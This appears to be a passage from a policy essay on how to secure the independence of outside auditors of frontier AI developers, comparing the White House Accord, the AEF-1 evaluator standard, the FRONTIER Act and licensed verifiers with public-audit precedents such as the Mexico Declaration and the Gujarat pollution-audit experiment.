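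Defenders can reply that the requirements for independence change far more slowly than testing methods do. A secure term of office means much the same now as it did in 2007, so a text about it should last. That seems right, but it also means that the speed of AI development is no reason to keep such a text vague. The Accord uses general wording both on how to test a model and on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the tester. The argument supports general wording only on testing, where methods are still immature, and exact wording on the rest.

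### Checklists and box-ticking

Detailed rules may also distort the work they govern. The best-known source of this argument is *The Audit Society*, a book by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE). According to an LSE summary of his research, organisations adopted numerical performance measures so that auditors would have something to inspect. Value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked, but they tended to draw effort towards measurable outputs and cost savings.

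An AI standard that required a fixed number of hours of adversarial testing could have a similar effect. A developer would complete the hours and stop, whether or not the testers had found the worst problems. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of gaming a rule. The cars' software detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

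But general texts can also produce boxes to tick. Under the December milestones, each signatory of the Accord must form an internal team and hire an auditor, and it could do both without anyone learning much about its models. Power's complaint also extends beyond long checklists to the drive to make organisations auditable, which a declaration calling for more audits might encourage.

Critics have questioned the mechanism behind the effects Power described. Power (2024) responds in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* by modelling the audit trail as a "formative process". If keeping records for auditors itself shapes an organisation, the choice of records matters whether a rule or a principle prompted it.

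The best defense of principles is that they let a supervisor tell a company that its completed checklist falls short of the aim. Under a pure rule, the company has complied and the supervisor has no grounds to object. But this defense again requires a supervisor. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether companies' incentives are a reason to prefer rules or principles, since a company that would game a tight rule might equally exploit a loose principle.

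### Something to appeal to under pressure

An auditor who complains about a government's plans to cut the auditor's powers can easily look self-interested. It helps to be able to point to a text that auditors around the world adopted and the UN General Assembly encouraged states to apply. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports public auditors and receives money from several governments, has built a procedure around this idea. It piloted parts of the procedure in North Macedonia and Somalia in 2019. IDI's *SAI Independence Rapid Advocacy Mechanism (SIRAM)* describes four stages:

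1. IDI learns of a threat and checks whether it is genuine and whether it affects one of the eight Mexico principles. It aims to reach a preliminary conclusion within 15 days. It offers support only if the audit office requests it or agrees to it.
2. IDI examines the threat more closely with the office and, where appropriate, with outsiders, and they plan a response. The target is 30 days from the first report.
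3. IDI and its partners act, with the office's agreement. They may issue statements to the authorities, send a mission to the country, campaign for the office or help to draft legislation.
4. They follow up, which can mean staying involved for a long time.

IDI thus uses the Mexico text first to decide what counts as a threat, then as the standard for its assessment, and finally as an authority to cite in public.

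For example, Costa Rica's audit institution, the Office of the Comptroller General, issued findings on a government building project and a customs inspection system. The presidency then accused it of arbitrary interpretations and of obstructing development. Proposals associated with a bill called the "Jaguar Law" would also have restricted the office's powers. IDI's *New SIRAM Report Highlights Growing Pressures* (2025) concludes that the executive's conduct violated Principle 3, which covers the auditor's mandate and discretion, and that the legislative proposals threatened that principle. IDI recommended that the executive stop interfering and that any reform involve the comptroller's office.

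By the time IDI published its report, some of the proposals had been withdrawn or ruled unconstitutional, while others were still under consideration. It is hard to credit the Mexico Declaration with this partly good outcome, because the rulings applied Costa Rica's constitution, which is binding law. But the declaration gave IDI a recognised standard for calling the pressure a breach, including public attacks by the presidency that may not have broken any law.

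Other governments have not given way. In Sierra Leone, parliament voted in 2024 to remove the auditor general, three years after she was suspended. In Cyprus, the auditor general was dismissed after a court made a finding of professional misconduct. IDI had been following both cases. The Cypriot one is harder to classify, because a court's decision may satisfy the principle that removal should be independent of the executive. According to IDI's *Report 2024*, 25 audit institutions had by then reported threats through the mechanism, and 18 responses had fully or mostly addressed the threat, though IDI's own staff made that assessment.

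Defenders of broad principles can point to the heads of audit institutions consulted for OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions*, who regard advocacy as making a major difference when they face threats. In *Developing Relevant and Innovative Approaches to Support SAI Independence*, Ndjemba, an IDI official, considers the influence of aid donors critical to making it work. This suggests that appeals to principle are more persuasive when the audience includes donors whose money the government wants.

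An evaluator under pressure from an AI developer could appeal in the same way to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which has a condition against retaliation. But the letter names nobody to receive the complaint, investigate it within 15 days and take it to people whose opinion the developer cares about. Appointing someone to do this would be cheap compared with setting up a regulator. Like IDI, though, they would learn only of the threats that are reported, which Ndjemba calls "a tip of the iceberg", and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a strong reason not to report any.

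### How soft texts harden

Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* makes the standard argument for starting with soft law. When states are unsure how a rule will affect them, they may bargain for years over a binding text or refuse it. A softer text lets them start, see how it works and decide later how firmly to commit. Abbott and Snidal, as quoted by Shaffer and Pollack, describe soft law as sometimes "a way station to harder legalization".

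In later work, Abbott and Snidal described three pathways. States can agree on a general framework and add detail later, start with a small group and let others join, or turn a non-binding promise into a binding one. They can also combine these pathways.

Public auditors have followed the first pathway more than the last. After adopting the Lima Declaration in 1977, they took thirty years to produce the more concrete Mexico principles. The Mexico congress also approved guidelines on good practice, and INTOSAI issued the principles and guidelines as two standards, ISSAI 10 and 11. In 2008 it began campaigning for UN recognition, which it received in December 2011. INTOSAI issued its detailed audit standards in addition to these documents.

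Most of the change has been in precision, rather than in obligation or delegation. States can still ignore the declarations. IDI assesses particular cases, which is a small step towards delegation, but it cannot issue binding rulings. Some of the precision came from the accounting profession, so not every later standard resulted from the Lima Declaration.

Thirty years is also far too long for AI. A defender could answer that a soft text can become more precise quickly, since the Accord gained dated milestones within about nine weeks of its signing. However, some of its wording became looser at the same time. And if auditors and companies publish nothing about what access the auditors asked for and what the companies refused, the people who draft the next text will have little to learn from.

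### Whether a signature costs anything

Critics of declarations often say that a developer loses nothing by signing one. Suppose one developer intends to open its records to an outside auditor and another does not. If neither loses anything by signing, and each loses very little by breaking its word, both will sign and the public cannot tell them apart. A binding agreement separates them better, because a company that breaks it risks legal penalties and a clearer loss of reputation. Shaffer and Pollack also report the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's argument that states choose soft law partly to limit the damage to their reputation if they later break it.

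A company that breaks a non-binding promise can still damage its reputation, but only if others can see that it broke the promise. They can easily see that a company missed a deadline for hiring an auditor, but it is very hard to prove that it failed to give "necessary" access. The objection that non-binding promises are hard to enforce is therefore strongest against the broadest declarations, which is a problem for people who defend them because they are broad.

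Shaffer and Pollack, following the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, distinguish compliance, which means that conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule changed the conduct. A company that already had an internal safety team complies with part of the Accord without doing anything new, so a high rate of compliance could mean only that the signatories promised what they were already doing. No audit institution fully met the Mexico Declaration in 2007, yet the text may still have led some governments to treat their auditors better. A better test of the Accord than its compliance rate will be whether companies give auditors access that outside evaluators did not have before.

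Some scholars argue that non-binding texts can change what the parties want, because repeated discussion and persuasion create shared norms. This is plausible but difficult to test, and a company with a lot of money at stake may be hard to persuade. The stronger answer to the critics is that even a promise that was easy to make can be hard to break after the signing, if somebody is organised to hold the signatory to it. Costa Rica's presidency was criticised even though the Mexico Declaration was non-binding, because IDI had the staff and the procedure to invoke it. The critics are right about declarations that nobody is organised to invoke.

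### Whether declarations delay firmer rules

A more serious objection is that a declaration can do harm by taking the place of a law. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states and other actors use soft law to undermine binding rules they dislike, as well as to prepare the way for hard law or fill in its details, the uses that optimists emphasize. They expect soft and hard law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree about who bears the burden. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods.

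The same two powers now differ on AI. The EU has a binding AI Act, while President Trump opposes federal legislation and prefers the Accord. A company could use the Accord to argue in Washington that a statute is unnecessary. It could also use the Accord in Brussels because, as Shaffer and Pollack note, a non-binding text can influence how a judge reads a binding one. If American companies settled on a modest form of outside audit under the Accord, they could present it as evidence of what "adequate" access normally means, which would weaken the EU's requirements even if their text stayed the same.

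None of this proves that the signatories intend delay, and they acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law. A declaration can only delay a rule that is on its way. Some scholars whom Shaffer and Pollack cite think governments produce soft law when negotiations over hard law have failed. If they are right, the alternative to a weak text may be no text. Because the president opposes legislation, the Accord is probably causing less delay in Washington than it would if Congress were close to passing a bill.

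Some delay may even be desirable. Schuett and colleagues think that prescribing specific safety practices too early would probably either fail to make AI safe enough or restrict its beneficial uses. That is a reason to wait before fixing test methods in law, but a poor reason to delay rules that stop a developer from owning its auditor or punishing it for bad news, because writing those rules doesn't require a better science of evaluation. The Accord sets no date after which its signatories would support legislation on independence and access, and drafters of such declarations could reduce the risk of delay by including one.

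## The case for operational audit standards

Advocates of operational standards argue that a clause guides conduct only if it rules out something a party might otherwise do, and only if an outsider can tell what it rules out. "The auditor must be independent", with no test of independence attached, rules out very little. It excludes the developer's own staff and presumably a subsidiary, but a developer can still call an evaluator independent even if the evaluator earns most of its income from the developer, employs people who left the developer last month, or lets the developer edit its report.

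The clause is even weaker than this suggests, because companies have reason to choose the cheapest and least intrusive arrangement it permits. A clause therefore secures roughly the weakest arrangement that satisfies it.

American courts gave the vague phrase "restraint of trade" a meaning over time, but the White House Accord gives no court or regulator the job of defining independence. Some professions already define it. An accounting firm that worked for a developer, for example, would generally follow its profession's rules on independence even where the Accord has none. However, the Accord lets a company choose an "auditor or evaluator", and evaluators have no comparable profession. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they work without a uniform set of rules and face a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess.

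Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, applies the argument to the Accord. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, and regulators and business customers would not know how much confidence to place in either. One evaluator might test controls that it helped to design. Another might issue a favourable report on a narrow scope, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

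Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter standards would probably bring it business. The article discloses this. Her interest is a reason to examine her proposed remedies closely, since requirements for qualifications and accreditation tend to favour firms that already have them. She accepts that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers. Her interest doesn't affect the diagnosis, which anyone can check by looking for a definition in the Accord.

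### Two evaluators under the Accord

The word "independent" can describe very different evaluators, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer can hire either of two evaluators. Evaluator A earns 60% of its revenue from the developer, has ten days for the work and needs the developer's approval to publish anything. Evaluator B gets its money from a pool that no single company controls, has three months for the work and decides what its report contains.

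Both evaluators satisfy the Accord. They are external because neither is part of the developer, and both can assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended" and report to the board committee. The developer would meet the December milestone by hiring either one by the end of the month. The Accord doesn't limit how much an evaluator may earn from one client, set a minimum time, or give evaluators a right to publish.

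The Accord therefore gives the developer no reason to choose B, which will take up more of its employees' time and may publish something embarrassing. A company that chose B anyway would get little credit for it, because a company that chose A would use the same phrase in its announcement.

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published a more exact text, AEF-1, almost ten months before the Accord. Transluce's *Governance* describes AEF-1, dated 4 December 2025, as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, founded the Forum and chairs it. The standard's full title begins *Minimum Operating Conditions*, and it applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet it in one evaluation and fall short in a later one.

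AEF-1 prohibits the system provider, the company whose model is being tested, from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator.

The same clause partly covers payment, since a company can control an evaluator through money without owning any of it. The Forum's open letter separately rules out pay that depends on the findings. Payment can also take forms other than cash. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, takes no fee from developers, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that developers have given it access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

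Evaluators must clearly disclose any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation, but such conflicts are not banned. The checklist includes more specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or one of its direct competitors. Another provision covers shares that a competitor holds in the evaluator.

The most practical requirements concern access, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. At a minimum, evaluators need open-ended query access, which lets them ask the model whatever they like. Ideally, they can also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment.

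Editorial freedom, which Adan and colleagues call analytic autonomy, covers the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the presentation of its results. It can still leave the developer some limited control over the text. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it also published its view that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a statement that a developer with a general right of approval could have removed.

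Finally, evaluators must be open about their methods, a requirement that other proposals also address. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to propose a template and checklist for reporting how an evaluation was done, which developers could add to their existing system cards. STREAM, another standard, lists what companies should share to show that their own evaluations were rigorous, so far mainly for chemical and biological weapons. Both mostly cover the evaluation itself, while AEF-1 largely covers the evaluator and the terms of the work.

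The two invented evaluators look quite different under these requirements.

| Requirement | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Control and payment | Doubtful: no ownership, but 60% of revenue may amount to financial control | Meets it, unless the developer dominates the pool |
| Conflicts of interest | Must disclose its dependence on the developer and its employees' ties | Must disclose its employees' ties and any relevant ties to contributors |
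| Access and computing power | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Time | Doubtful: ten days might do for one narrow test | Probably meets it |
| Editorial freedom | Fails | Meets it |
| Openness about methods | Fails if the developer withholds approval | Meets it |

AEF-1 separates the two, but A clearly fails it only on publication. "Financial control" and "sufficient time" are open to argument, as "independent" is, though less so. A could argue that a large customer does not control it, and that ten days are enough for what it agreed to test. A cap on the share of revenue from one developer would settle the first argument. The second is harder to settle with a number, because the time needed depends on the test.

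B could also fail, because three months and full control of the text are of little use if the developer gives B only the access any customer has.

### Early use, and a study of African projects

The Forum's letter links to three early adopters: Transluce, for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health; METR, for a report on risks at several frontier developers; and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. Transluce chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that its staff contributed to AEF-1. Drafters are often the first to use a new standard, and public auditors also wrote their own standards. But the early record therefore contains little evidence about evaluators who might find the requirements inconvenient.

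Evaluators also complete the checklist for their own work. In the terms used earlier, AEF-1 has fair precision, almost no obligation and very little delegation. METR, one of its early users, evidently wanted more precision too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for clearer standards than its pilot had achieved on what developers should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

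The November 2026 study by Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to evaluators who did not write it. It examined twelve African AI evaluation projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025, mainly using its own framework. The framework separates authority over design (who decides what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, money and access to models). Three researchers coded each project independently from public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

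Only eight of the twelve could be measured against AEF-1. In two of the others, no African author had a role in design or analysis, and the remaining two reviewed existing evidence without running any models. None of the eight documented all of AEF-1's conditions for its African participants.

This result does not show that the African evaluations were poor. Adan and colleagues point out that few academic evaluations anywhere would pass, that a condition may have existed without being documented, and that AEF-1 was designed for outside tests of companies' systems, which some of these projects were not.

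The reasons for falling short are more informative than the total. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for an international testing exercise, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform, and there is no record that Kenya's institute ran any model. The Uhura project translated two sets of test questions into six African languages and tried them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It relied on free credits from OpenAI, which employed several of its co-authors and could have withdrawn access. Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African university project came closest to the standard, and were held back by a shortage of money or volunteers rather than by a provider. For most of these projects, either yes or no would be a reasonable answer to whether they were "independent". Applying AEF-1 at least shows that Kenya's institute needed direct access, Uhura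 needed access that would last, and Sunbird needed money.

Control of the design alone did not bring more than partial independence in any of the projects. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues admit, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, it is a useful warning about Evaluator B, because control over the text does not give an evaluator anything to report.

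The study also criticises the standard. AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access for somebody to assess, and its drafters mostly came from organisations that already had the resources to comply. Because it is applied to one evaluation at a time, it can miss the problem all twelve projects shared, that their funding or credits were due to run out.

### The gaps in AEF-1

In December, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a sharper critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and scientific publishing, where industry money has long biased results, and finds five gaps.

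The first is recent employment. AEF-1's checklist covers people who work for the developer at the same time as they evaluate it, so it misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer. The journal PNAS treats interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submitted a manuscript. During one assessment of Anthropic, a member of the evaluation team was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate. The link Bak-Coleman gives for this case leads to the assessment's own disclosures, so the general duty to disclose apparently brought the discussion to light even though the specific question did not.

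The second gap is that the clause on control applies only to the company under evaluation. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaching that clause, and might well prefer harsh findings. AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose the competitor's shareholding, but would not bar the arrangement on that basis. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. In a similar situation, American heart associations let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

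Bak-Coleman uses an invented family to introduce the other gaps. A man gives his sister his shares in an AI developer and founds an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the developer, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job, and he worries that an unfavourable report would lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company. The checklist has no specific prompt that would reveal the sister's shares, the father's investment or the brother's hopes for the job and future evaluations.

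The father's position resembles the pattern Bak-Coleman (2026) describes in his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support organisations offering to evaluate those companies. The post shows such connections but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding. Bak-Coleman argues that the appearance of influence matters in itself, because the public has to be able to trust the result.

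The only response he reports from the Forum's side came from people involved in it, who answered the first post by pointing him to AEF-1. The standard's defenders can fairly argue that it sets minimum conditions, and that its duty to disclose "potential conflicts of interest" is wide enough to cover a sister's shares or a job offer even if no question mentions them. But a busy evaluator will answer only the questions on the form, and people often misjudge which of their own ties look suspicious to others.

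Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a frontier developer, so a ban on hiring them would leave fewer competent evaluators in an already small field. But PNAS's 48-month rule only requires disclosure, and AEF-1 could include a similar rule without excluding anyone. Closing a gap also doesn't have to make the standard longer. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes up about one.

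### The EU AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The EU's AI Office is working on a more official way to decide who counts as independent. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the Office wants to develop a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they test for and skill in evaluation, and should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

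Those three kinds of influence are close to AEF-1's organisational and financial control, but "influence" is a wider term than "control". Evaluator A could argue that a customer providing 60% of its revenue doesn't control it, but could hardly deny that the customer has influence.

Unlike a pass mark, a score can also record that an evaluator is fairly independent, which is more realistic in a field where almost everyone has some tie to the industry. But someone has to decide how to combine the parts of the score. If the Office added them up, a brilliant team that depended on one developer could outscore a competent team that depended on none, so the Office would need to set a minimum for independence that skill could not offset. The participants suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence.

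The Office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, so some of them were presumably commenting on criteria that the Office may later apply to them. That seems unavoidable, since few other people know enough. The bigger difference from AEF-1 is that the Office has to judge whether developers comply with the AI Act and could use the scores to do so. The report gives only the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

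California is also considering whether to define an adequate AI audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to advise on the question. He has also signed laws on standards for "independent verification organizations" and on a registry of evaluators, according to the article.

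### Whether a leaky standard is better than a broad principle

Bak-Coleman's list of gaps is one of the better arguments for precise standards. He could find the gaps because AEF-1 commits its users to specific wording. A critic of the Accord can object that it doesn't define independence, but can't point to a question that should have mentioned consultants. Several of the gaps could also be fixed with short edits. For example, the question about employment could cover the past four years and any current talks about a job.

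Readers may trust a completed checklist more than they should. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 evaluators have a serious conflict of interest. If evaluators only have to call themselves "independent", none of the 40 are excluded, and each report has a 40% chance of coming from an evaluator with a conflict. A checklist that catches half of the 40 leaves 80 evaluators, of whom 20, or 25%, have a conflict. This helps readers who remember the remaining 25% risk, but those who treat the checklist as proof of independence may rely on a report they would otherwise have doubted. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. Grading audits by depth, as the proposed AI Assurance Levels do, is one way to stop readers from treating every audit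 as equally strong.

Precise questions and a general principle can also work together. Under METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The principle is broad, but this test lets staff use it to rule out particular conflicts. It could catch a job offer, a sister's shares or a donor's investment without a separate question for each. Its weakness is that staff have to imagine what the outsider would think, which they could address by asking a real outsider.

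A standard with loopholes is therefore better than an undefined word, provided that its users present it as a minimum and keep a general duty to cover what its specific questions miss. It is probably worse than a broad principle that someone outside the evaluator applies and enforces, but the Accord offers no such principle.

One of the gaps Bak-Coleman identifies, the hope of future access, will remain however good the drafting is. An evaluator with no shares, no relatives in the industry and no job offer still wants the developer to invite it back. Readers learn almost nothing when an evaluator discloses this hope, because nearly every outside evaluator has it. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator would weaken it. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a change can alter what auditors report.

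## The case for binding duties and independent money

Even if AEF-1 had no gaps, a developer could still choose its evaluator, pay it, and replace it the next year if it disliked the report. Advocates of binding duties think this power matters more than the wording of any standard, because an evaluator that wants to keep a client can find a lenient reading of almost any rule.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluators to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another. The US government had given the agencies official status, but that alone did not keep them honest.

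On this view, the law must both require the developer to undergo an audit and ensure that the auditor's income doesn't depend on what the developer thinks of the result.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on independent money comes from factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The state certified the third-party auditors and limited how many consecutive years they could audit the same plant, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

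Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, higher than the usual market price.
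- Technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The true figure, based on repeat measurements, was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors were making them up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the worst polluters cut the most.

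Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at plants that did not pay them. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent auditors.

The experiment made all four changes at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might have done little without the repeat measurements. Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant and an agreed way to measure it. The experiment therefore shows that a precise standard can fail when the client pays the auditor, but not that independent money would work without one.

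### Statutory audit duties

When a statute requires audits, a developer can't choose whether to have an auditor. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois will need an annual audit by competent auditors who are financially independent of them.

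In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, the sponsors of the three state laws also called on the companies to negotiate a voluntary framework for pacing AI development, which third parties could verify. They did not ask for a statutory audit. They said that the framework would not replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on statutes alone, because it comes from legislators who have passed them.

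The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two levels of scrutiny. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The White House Accord has no equivalent of this second level, since it covers only whether controls are "operating as intended". Violations of the act could cost up to $1 million a day.

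Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation of his own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training matters most here because it would let the government act on an evaluator's warning. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Even Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems earlier.

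| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | The state designates verifiers; no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | Law since spring 2026 | The state may approve up to five verifiers; using one is voluntary but can help a company in court |
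| Ohio HB 628 | Bill introduced in December 2025 | Voluntary licences for verifiers |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In a House committee; sponsors are revising it | Annual audits, plus licensed verification for the largest developers |
| Amodei's proposals | Published in November 2026; not a bill | Outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block training |

The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The original text would have barred states from adding their own audit duties. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, but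 the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, and Ted Lieu, one of their new House leaders, is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

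### Licensed verifiers

Licensed verifiers, usually called independent verification organisations, are private bodies that a government authorises to judge AI developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea of "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the outcome it wants and private regulators compete to secure it. Under the FRONTIER Act the process would work as follows:

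1. An organisation applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a plan covering its tests, its staff and how it will keep its methods up to date. The official must find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
2. The developer retains one of the licensed verifiers and gives it the unredacted records, systems and staff that it reasonably needs. The verifier's report must describe any material limit on access.
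3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A redacted report must appear within 30 days, and officials can challenge the redactions.
5. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to reproduce a finding. A verifier loses its licence if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it approved prove inadequately protected. It keeps the licence if it had reported the problem and the developer failed to act.

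This supplies much of what the Accord lacks. However, verifiers would test whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. A company hired by the developer would be the first to interpret that test.

Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that a verification market would give the public a source of information other than the companies. They point out that people know about this summer's hacking incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them. But the conflict of interest that AI Frontiers sees in developer-chosen auditors would remain. The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict only if failures come to light. If catastrophes are rare, a lenient verifier could do well for years before anyone noticed. The bill would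 also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody proved wilful misconduct.

Kalkar and colleagues would keep the licences but stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. A statute would require companies to pay into a fund in advance, and an administrator independent of the companies would assign and pay the verifiers. The fund would also reserve money for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This plan closely resembles the Gujarat arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from such a fund, though it would also subject those organisations to more checking than they face today.

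An earlier plan in Tech Policy Press would start with a voluntary fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time, and the fund would rotate assessors between companies. The fund needs no statute, so it could begin sooner. But a company that disliked the results could stop contributing, and a fund is supposed to remove that kind of pressure.

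### A supervisor for the auditors

American companies still choose their own auditors, but those auditors now have a supervisor. Enron, an energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions for consulting while the firm was also auditing its accounts, which concealed a huge fraud. In 2002, Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The board inspects samples of audit firms' work and can punish bad work.

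Listed companies and brokers must pay fees to support the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget. The fees fund the board's supervision, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor may therefore please its client by being lenient, but it risks an inspector finding out. Kalkar and colleagues borrow this fee system and go further, since their fund would also pay for the evaluations.

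They propose that a supervisor of AI verifiers inspect a random sample of evaluations, plus the most important ones and those that draw credible complaints. It would accept the work, ask for corrections or declare it materially deficient. Serious failures would stop a verifier from taking new assignments. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they examine. To check an evaluation properly, the supervisor would need the verifier's notes and access to the same version of the model. The FRONTIER Act contains part of such a system because it would give the government the notes on request and let it order a repeat assessment.

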